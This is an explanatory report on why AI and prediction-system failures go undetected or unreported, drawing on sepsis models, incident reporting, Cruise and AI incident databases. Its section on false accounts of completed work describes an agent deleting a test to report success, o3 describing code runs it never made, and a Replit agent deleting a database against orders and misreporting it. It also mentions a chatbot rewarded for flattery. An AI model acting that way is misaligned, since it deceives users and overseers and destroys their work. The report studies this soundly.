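Solozobov added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A monitor that worked without ground truth detected input drift in every test, and also detected mixtures of input and concept drift. It did not detect concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, and a better monitor of the inputs would not have either. Fraudsters can exploit this by making thefts resemble ordinary purchases.

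A change in inputs can also be harmless, so an alert does not prove that a model has become less accurate. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, monitors on 22 inputs gave occasional alerts before any drift began, and the alerts did not track the size of the drift. Staff who investigate many alerts and find nothing may start to ignore them.

Sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Hospitals could see the jump without waiting for diagnoses, but they could not tell from the count alone whether more patients had sepsis or the software was mistaking another illness for it.

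### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital tool warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 60 of them would without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 45 of the 60 cases, so 15 patients deteriorate. An analyst who compares the warnings with the outcomes would count 85 false alarms instead of 40, and conclude that 15% of the warnings were correct instead of 60%.

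The tool also seems to miss a larger share of cases than it does. If 20 patients deteriorate without a warning, its true sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the analyst sees 15 out of 35, or 43%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same effect in simulations. When a model's warnings raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was wrong by about 40% and the observed share of correct warnings by about 65%, even though the model's real performance had not changed. A hospital that trusted the observed figures might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

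Withholding warnings about randomly chosen patients would give a fair test of the tool, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this could put those patients at risk once doctors rely on it. They instead propose a statistical correction, which needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works.

Acting on predictions can also make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital treats only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted,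 and its measured accuracy improves.

The proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. But it shows that a hospital cannot judge whether a model is helping patients from its accuracy after deployment alone. The hospital also needs to know how its treatment decisions changed and what effect the treatment has.

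### Averages that hide a group

An overall figure is weak evidence about a group that contributes few cases to it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the model's warnings could not have changed the outcomes.

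The table gives the results by age. The numbers of cases caught follow from the published rates.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Cases caught | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 19 | 35% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 262 | 59% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 369 | 67% | 0.75 |
| All | 1,049 | 650 | 62% | 0.86 |

The model caught 62% of all cases but only 35% of those in the youngest patients. If it had caught none of the 54 cases in that group, the overall figure would have dropped only to 60%. A hospital that tracked only the overall figure could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation.

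The last column, AUC (area under the curve), could mislead a hospital further. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The youngest group has the highest AUC but the lowest sensitivity. Young patients with sepsis tended to score higher than other young patients, but often not high enough to trigger an alert.

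With only 54 cases, the true sensitivity for young patients could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Small groups are therefore hard to check even when someone thinks to do so. A deployer also cannot compare groups it does not record, such as patients who speak a different language from their doctors.

### Measures that reward the fault

If a company judges a chatbot by its users' ratings, flattery can look like an improvement. A user who shares a poor business plan may rate praise higher than an honest warning, so ratings can rise as the advice gets worse. This risk became well known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

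A similar error can make medical tools look more accurate than they are. Researchers tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,000 adults in hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). When they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

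The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs of what doctors already believed. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and those orders enter the records that the model uses. An evaluation that includes late predictions gives the model credit for warnings that doctors no longer need.

A system's measured performance also depends on what is counted. Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they repeatedly checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The first method gave about six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24. The second is closer to the experience of a nurse who must respond to each alert, although its results depend on the time limits the researchers chose.

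### False accounts of completed work

A user who gives an AI agent a long task often reads only the agent's summary of the result. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix code that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test and reports that all tests pass. The programmer thinks the code is fixed, and any monitor that relies on the agent's report records a success.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that the model often described running code, although it had no tool for doing so. A few months later, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent's messages stated that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it.

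An invented test result is much harder to notice than Lemkin's missing database, because it looks the same as a real one. Pandey's study of agents found that general performance figures may not help either. Comparing the agent's account with a log that the agent cannot edit is more reliable.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which tested the model on patients whose data Epic had not used to develop it.

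The researchers reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers compared these scores with a definition of sepsis based on government surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and signs of organ damage. They excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

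At an alert threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred (7% of all hospitalisations), so its sensitivity was 33%. It missed these cases even though it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

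Much of the disagreement came from the choice of ground truth. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Under Epic's definition, the model could score well by identifying cases that doctors had already recognised.

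Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Jercich reports this reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* but notes that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught more of the missed cases or changed the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

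Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. However, Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics, which leaves nearly 700 who had neither an alert nor timely treatment.

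Later in 2021, Epic publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This does not necessarily conflict with the Michigan study, which did not test whether the alerts improved patients' health. A weak predictor can still help if its alerts make staff act sooner.

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust the new model using their own patients' data.

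The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. When they set the new version to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours.

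Those figures leave out some of the patients who became ill soonest. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available. That excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which would have made the model seem more accurate. However, the overall rate of sepsis did not change noticeably.

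Epic said that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. In 2026, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* described a review that calculated an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic objected that most of the studies had tested its older models, but the result is relevant to hospitals that still use those models.

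Michigan's hospital already had both the scores and the patients' records, so detecting the failure required no new data. Someone had to choose a definition of sepsis, discard the predictions that came too late to help, and count the missed cases.

### Which problems are new

Most of these problems are older than today's AI. The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and Kozodoi and colleagues cite research on rejected loan applicants from 1993. Any warning that people act on can prevent the event it predicts, including one a doctor makes without a computer. Averages and poor measures of success, such as Norway's telehealth adoption figures, also misled people who evaluated older systems.

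Ordinary software can also become outdated. If a payroll program contains last year's tax rate, every payslip looks normal but is wrong. An auditor can check the rate in the program against the law, but a machine-learning model may have no single rule to inspect. The second Epic model, for example, combines 66 features in a large set of decision trees, so a hospital has to find most errors by comparing scores with outcomes.

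False accounts of completed work are the closest to a new problem. Older programs could display "file saved" when the save had failed, but a programmer could usually trace the message to a line of code and reproduce the error. An AI agent writes a different account each time, and a false one can include convincing details of work the agent never did.

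## Why people who notice a failure do not report it

People who notice a failure may not attribute it to an AI system, and those who do may still not report it. Attribution is often hardest for the people the system harmed, because they may not know that anyone used AI.

### Patients who do not know that AI was involved

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines diagnostic AI systems in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana whose results can lead to action without a mandatory check by a clinician.

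In Tanzania, tuberculosis screening programmes have used CAD4TB, software that looks for signs of the disease in chest X-rays. It can work without internet access or a trained reader on site, which is useful where radiologists are scarce. Brown and Yamoah write that patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it makes mistakes, and have no formal way to ask for a human check. In Zambia, researchers found that AI tools for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis performed well in tests, but the published accounts do not cover what patients knew. In Ghana, mobile networks and digital health companies offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and advise users whether to seek care. Users may not be able to tell from the screen that an AI system is assessing them. All three countries have national AI strategies, but none requires anyone to tell patients when AI is used in their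 care.

People are especially unlikely to blame the software when its mistake is a missed case. Suppose the tuberculosis software wrongly clears a woman who becomes seriously ill four months later. She may think she caught the disease after the screening, or that a doctor misread the X-ray. If she complains, the clinic will probably record a complaint about its staff. If the software had wrongly flagged her instead, a follow-up test would have revealed the mistake.

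Brown and Yamoah relied on published studies and policy documents, not interviews with patients or clinic staff. Health workers may mention the software to patients even when a validation study does not report it. Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that some patients may guess that AI is involved, and that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems. They propose that health workers tell patients, in the patients' own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they can ask for a human review. This would make it easier for patients to attribute a wrong result to the software, but only if they later discover that the result was wrong.

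### Model error or user error

Staff who know that a system is in use may still be unable to tell whether it caused a harm. Suppose a patient in a hospital that uses a prediction tool dies of sepsis without getting antibiotics in time. The table shows four possible causes.

| What went wrong | What people may assume | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave the patient a low score | Staff missed the signs | The stored score and the data behind it |
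| The score was high, but the hospital had set the alert threshold higher | The model missed the case | The hospital's settings |
| A nurse dismissed a correct alert | The nurse was careless | The alert log, including earlier false alarms |
| A laboratory result reached the model too late | The model missed the case | The time stamps on the data |

Only the first is clearly a model error, though the third is partly one if the nurse had already dealt with 30 false alarms that day. The hospital has the logs and the developer knows how the model works, so neither may be able to determine the cause alone. The nurse's action is the easiest part to see, and a nurse who reports the tool may prompt an investigation of their own conduct.

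### What each actor knows, gains and risks

Each group that might report a failure has different information and different reasons to stay silent.

| Actor | What it usually knows | What it could gain by reporting | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | The harm, but often not the AI's role | Compensation or a corrected decision | Time, legal costs and loss of privacy |
| Frontline staff | How the system behaves in daily work | A better tool, if somebody acts | Blame and extra work |
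| Managers | Problems across a whole team | An early chance to fix them | Looking responsible for a bad purchase or poor supervision |
| Deployers | Outcomes, complaints and system logs | Help from the developer, and protection if the fault becomes public later | Lawsuits, bad publicity and breach of contract |
| Developers | How the model works, and complaints from many customers | Credibility with regulators and customers | Lost sales, recalls and liability |
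| Funders | Mostly what the projects they pay for tell them | Better decisions about future grants | Admitting that the money achieved little |

Frontline staff have another option, which is to override the tool or work around it and tell nobody.

A public report mostly benefits people other than the one who makes it. Suppose a hospital spends $20,000 on staff time and legal advice to report a fault in a widely used tool, and the warning saves 50 other hospitals $10,000 each. The others save $500,000 in total, but the hospital that reported the fault is $20,000 worse off. A manager with a limited budget could decide not to report without wanting to hide anything. The donors Heeks described, who avoid evaluating their projects, are in a similar position.

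Developers also seem to face little pressure to explain failures that are already public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 cases in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. Many incidents in which a major technology company both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, even though responsibility was obvious. The true response rate may be higher, because companies can respond to victims privately or issue statements that the editors don't record.

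### Fear, lack of time and futility among clinicians

Much of the evidence on why staff stay silent comes from hospitals and airlines, which had reporting systems long before today's AI. Most of it is about human errors and equipment faults, but staff who notice an AI failure often have to use the same forms and answer to the same managers.

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) reports an anonymous survey of 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Almost everyone knew their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% of the doctors knew how to find the form. The most common barrier was lack of feedback, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses mentioned. More than half of the doctors said the form took too long, and 48% of nurses said they forgot to report when the ward was busy.

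Fear of punishment was not a major barrier in that survey. The reporting system gave staff legal immunity, which may have reassured them. Evans and colleagues also caution that people may have given socially acceptable answers despite the anonymity.

Other surveys found much more fear. Of 211 cancer-care staff surveyed for *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% worried about legal action and 61% did not want to get into trouble. Discipline and blame were also among the main barriers for 308 Jordanian nurses in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and found that fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 of 748 mentions of barriers, more than any other kind. These counts partly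 reflect what researchers chose to ask about.

Japanese trainee doctors had more practical objections. About 5,800 answered the survey in *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*. The time needed to report was a barrier for 45% and unclear criteria for 33%, while only 6% expected punishment. The answers also differed between doctors who had filed a report and those who had not:

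| Barrier | Had filed a report | Had never filed one |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting takes time | 52% | 39% |
| No feedback | 13% | 7% |
| Nothing will improve | 8% | 5% |
| Does not know the procedure | 6% | 29% |

Training might persuade more doctors to file a first report, but hospitals would probably also need shorter forms and better feedback to get them to file another.

Some staff do not know who should report a failure or where to send the report. In the cancer-care survey, 18% did not know who was responsible for reporting. In an American survey of 120 internists, 41% were unfamiliar with their institution's safety process, according to *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of research on medical devices. An AI tool can make this worse, because a nurse might reasonably contact the IT desk, the patient-safety office, the developer or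 a regulator. If the IT desk restarts the software and closes the request, the safety office may never hear about the failure.

Whether people report a failure also depends on the kind of event. Staff in South Australia reported falls most often and pressure sores least often. A fall happens at a particular moment and often has a witness, whereas a pressure sore develops gradually. Of the doctors, 81% thought they should always report giving a patient the wrong treatment, but only 57% thought they should always report it when a patient did not receive necessary treatment. An AI system that fails to warn about a sick patient usually causes the second kind of error.

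Some doctors don't report mistakes because they believe mistakes are inevitable. Waring (2005), in *Beyond Blame*, interviewed 28 specialist physicians in the United Kingdom and found that this belief was common and discouraged reporting, as did blame. Staff who use AI could easily adopt the same attitude. If they expect a tool to be wrong several times a day, they have little reason to report each mistake, even if mistakes become more frequent.

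These surveys mostly measure attitudes, and people do not always know why they failed to act. A study of 251 critical-care nurses in Iran asked about actual errors. According to *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 49% of the nurses had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They mentioned many of the same barriers, including blame, financial penalties, lack of feedback and no clear definition of an error.

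### Unreported events among pilots

Aviation is a common model for AI incident reporting, but pilots also leave many incidents unreported. Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, asked 86 pilots at one airline how many safety-related events they had experienced in the past year and how many they had reported. For example, pilots reported 9 of 12 cases in which their aircraft came too close to another, so 25% went unreported.

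The table gives some of the results, excluding events whose consequences the crew fully controlled.

| Event | Number experienced | Unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 338 | 96% |
| Departure from standard procedures | 140 | 97% |
| Landing after an unstable approach | 32 | 97% |
| Wrong take-off data or calculation | 25 | 100% |
| Near miss on the ground | 9 | 33% |
| Too close to another aircraft | 12 | 25% |
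| Hard landing | 4 | 0% |

Pilots may be more willing to report events that somebody else could discover. An air traffic controller can see two aircraft come too close and instruments can record a hard landing, but a pilot's tiredness may leave no record. The difference in reporting could also be due to how severe the events were. Some of the numbers are very small, and all of them depend on the pilots' memories.

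Short-haul pilots ranked complicated reporting software as their first reason for not reporting, followed by negative reactions from superiors and the lack of change after a report. Long-haul pilots ranked their superiors' reactions first. Of all the pilots, 47% said they wrote fewer reports than ten years earlier, and only 3% said they wrote more.

Fear was the main reason for not reporting in an Australian survey of 270 pilots, *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*. More than half (54%) lacked confidence in their employer's "just culture", a policy of not automatically punishing honest mistakes, so they withheld safety information or reported it selectively. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece described similar fears of blame, stigma and damage to their careers. An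 AI company that copied an airline's reporting form would still have to convince its staff that it was safe to use.

### Contracts for health record software

Contracts can make a deployer afraid to report a failure even when its staff are willing. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda drew attention in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* to "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for health record software, under which the customer agrees not to hold the developer liable for harm involving the product. They argued that this shifted responsibility to hospitals and clinicians, even those who had followed the developer's instructions. Clinicians often cannot spot a mistake in the software, such as a dose calculated from the wrong weight, although developers could point out in their defense that clinicians make the final decision and that hospitals often change a product's settings.

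Some contracts also had nondisclosure terms that treated screenshots or descriptions of a fault as the developer's confidential information. A hospital that found a dangerous display could tell the developer but might break its contract by showing the display to another hospital.

The United States limited these restrictions through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and a federal rule issued in 2020. Under the rule, developers of government-certified health software generally could not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it. Developers could still protect some intellectual property and restrict discussion of parts of the software that users do not see, but they could not restrict reports to government agencies or patient-safety organisations about adverse events and hazards.

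The rule did not ban "hold harmless" clauses or cover developers without certified products. A hospital could therefore have the right to discuss its record system but not a separate AI tool that uses the same patient data. It is hard to tell how many reports the old contracts prevented, because a hospital that obeyed a nondisclosure term would have left no public report to count.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

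AI developers can restrict their own employees too. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the restriction existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth more than all their other savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, declined to sign.

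OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the term from its exit documents, told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. The ban remained where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Employees still had to protect confidential information.

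In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies called for an end to such bans and for anonymous ways to raise concerns. Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged people from contacting regulators. Whistleblower laws can override some private agreements, but an employee who is unsure of the law may not take the risk.

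The episode is good evidence that some people who knew a developer's systems well had a strong financial reason to stay silent. It is weaker evidence that they concealed particular failures, because Piper reported on the terms of the agreements, not on an incident they had kept secret.

### The Cruise robotaxi accident

After an accident in October 2023, many employees of Cruise, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, knew within hours what the company's car had done. Cruise still left the most serious fact out of two reports to a federal regulator.

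On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

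Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report give a timeline. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos and noticed a trail of blood that showed the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in an online channel with 77 members that the car had driven on after the collision. At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders discussed whether to correct a press statement that did not mention the dragging, and decided not to. According to Cruise's published findings, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day.

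Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole accident and answer any questions, but they did not point out the dragging. Internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the full video clearly in three meetings, including one with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. In an internal discussion after the DMV meeting, one employee wrote, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

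NHTSA requires a written description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise sent its first report on the afternoon of 3 October and omitted the dragging, although it had uploaded the full video to NHTSA about an hour earlier. The employee who had set up the reporting process believed the report should have included the dragging, but was on holiday at the time.

The second report, due after ten days, also omitted the dragging, this time because of a misunderstanding. A paralegal asked colleagues for any updates, particularly about the woman. One replied that there were none, referring only to her medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the whole accident. Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report on 2 November, after GM urged it to be more thorough.

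By then the omission was public. City officials had noticed the movement on the afternoon of 3 October, when they saw the video without technical problems. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October. The DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA, according to CalMatters (2023), and obtained the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

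The financial penalties came later:

- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports and quarterly meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).
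- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and to meet conditions for three years in order to avoid prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the other consequences. GM paid the injured woman a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist (2024). Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and stopped its driverless service nationwide. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition. No one can say how much of this Cruise could have avoided by being open, because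 the accident itself was serious and had exposed a fault in the software.

Investigators also reached different conclusions about intent. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that employees had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards officials and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The criminal charge concerned Cruise's written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel's finding rested largely on the attempts to show the video.

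### Reasonable grounds for silence

Some information about a failure should stay private. The contractor who photographed the Cruise accident had to bring the phone to the company instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel, and believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy. Security can also justify delaying disclosure. If a developer publishes the exact wording that defeats a chatbot's safeguards before fixing the problem, more people will use that wording.

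Staff may also describe their own mistakes more fully in an internal review if they know that no lawyer or journalist will read the account. In the cancer-care survey, 29% of respondents lacked confidence that the information they provided would stay confidential. South Australia's system gave immunity to people who reported and limited access to authorised hospital staff. However, a hospital can keep the names of patients and nurses secret and still warn other hospitals that a tool misreads a laboratory value, and confidential reporting channels depend on this.

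Many people also stay silent because an event seems trivial, and they are often right. About half of the doctors in South Australia gave this as a reason. The 86 airline pilots recalled 2,707 departures from standard procedures in a year, or about 31 each, including those they had fully controlled. If pilots reported every departure, an airline with 1,000 pilots would receive about 31,000 reports a year of this kind alone, and safety staff who had to read them all might overlook something important. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest regular anonymous surveys, which could show whether minor events are becoming more common without requiring a report on each one.

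People can wrongly judge an event to be trivial if they decide before they have the facts. Cruise's response team first classified the San Francisco accident as a minor collision, then changed it to the most serious category an hour and 42 minutes later.

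## What public records of AI failures contain and omit

The main public collections of AI incidents depend on news reports, because the organisations that know most about failures rarely contribute. The founder of the AI Incident Database expected companies and governments to collect and share their own cases, but eight years later this has not happened as hoped, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). A written account of how a product hurt someone would help engineers, but a court could order the company to give it to people who are suing. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Governments find it easier to collect reports of security flaws than evidence that could make powerful companies liable for harm.

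### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database began with Google searches. Its compilers opened promising links on the first three pages of results and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. Mengesha and colleagues report that most of today's contributors read an article about an incident and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts or translate foreign reports. Of the 5,866 submissions they counted, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named people, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads.

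Editors then apply a growing set of rules to decide whether to accept the submission. In their checklist, Atherton and McGregor remind editors to confirm that the entry describes a specific event, that the harm goes beyond "ordinary friction", and that a later article or lawsuit about the same event has not been mistakenly added as a second entry.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also relies on contributors and public sources. Its entries describe the system, the harm and the developer's or deployer's response, such as an apology or a suspension.

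The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. The news service Event Registry groups articles about the same event and passes on those that involve AI. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards. It is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

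| Collection | Main source | Who or what selects cases | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Articles that contributors submit | Human editors | 1,460 incidents (2026) |
| AIAAIC repository | Public reports that contributors find | People | 2,109 entries (October 2025) |
| OECD monitor | A news service | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |

### Which failures reach the news

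A failure is most likely to enter these collections if it is sudden, obviously involves AI and harms someone who speaks English and can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online and a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. They rate the chances of being recorded as moderate for discrimination that comes out in a lawsuit or a failure that academics discover. The chances are low for slow harm to poor or remote communities in an unregulated industry.

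Failures of consumer products are also easier to record because users can see them. Someone who gets a disturbing answer from a chatbot can post a screenshot within minutes, and researchers can collect the post even if no journalist does. A patient whose sepsis score was too low, however, has probably never seen the score and so can't report the error.

The bias towards rich countries also affects research that draws on the databases. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studies campaigns against harmful algorithms, collected from three incident databases, research articles and conversations with experts. American and European cases dominated the initial set, so the researchers also searched for cases elsewhere, including South Korea, Argentina, Jordan and India. Even then, 24 of the final 40 cases were in the United States.

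### One entry, one victim or thousands

An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one injured person or a national scandal. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. The editors could have treated each family as a separate incident, but they made one entry for the whole scandal. Some crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have their own entries, but another entry covers an investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

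To deal with repetition, the editors proposed recording a "variant" when the same system causes a similar harm for the same reasons as in a known incident (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). This would make a chatbot's repeated mistakes easier to record, but someone would still have to report each one.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, can count one event as several incidents. It processes news in a moving four-day window, so an article about a death and another about the family's lawsuit a year later may produce two entries. The monitor also picks up articles about general patterns.

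Mengesha and colleagues show how much these choices matter. They searched both collections for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, which they narrowed to three individual cases. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the new entries described widespread patterns. An analyst using the same data could therefore report a sixfold increase by counting entries, or a more than five thousandfold increase by counting events.

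### Why organisations abandon AI systems

The reasons for abandoning AI systems that appear in public records are very different from those practitioners give. *To Build or Not to Build?*, by Chappidi and Singh, compares the two. Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC repository's 2,109 entries for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal" in the field that records an organisation's response. They excluded 52 of the 143 matches because they did not involve an AI system or because the organisation had not abandoned it. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed driving in Pittsburgh.

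That left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the repository. Chappidi and Singh's survey of practitioners produced 17 cases. In 12 of these the organisation had abandoned the system, and in the other five it continued with the system although the respondent thought it should have stopped.

| Reason (a case can have several) | AIAAIC repository (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
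| Feedback or protest from people with a stake in the system | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance | 23 | 14 |
| Problems within the organisation | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the repository's cases but only 18% of the survey's. The contrast remains if the five systems that were never abandoned are left out, since 3 of the other 12 cases involved ethical concerns and 11 involved development problems. (The paper's text gives slightly different repository counts for some reasons, such as 3 instead of 10 for problems within the organisation.)

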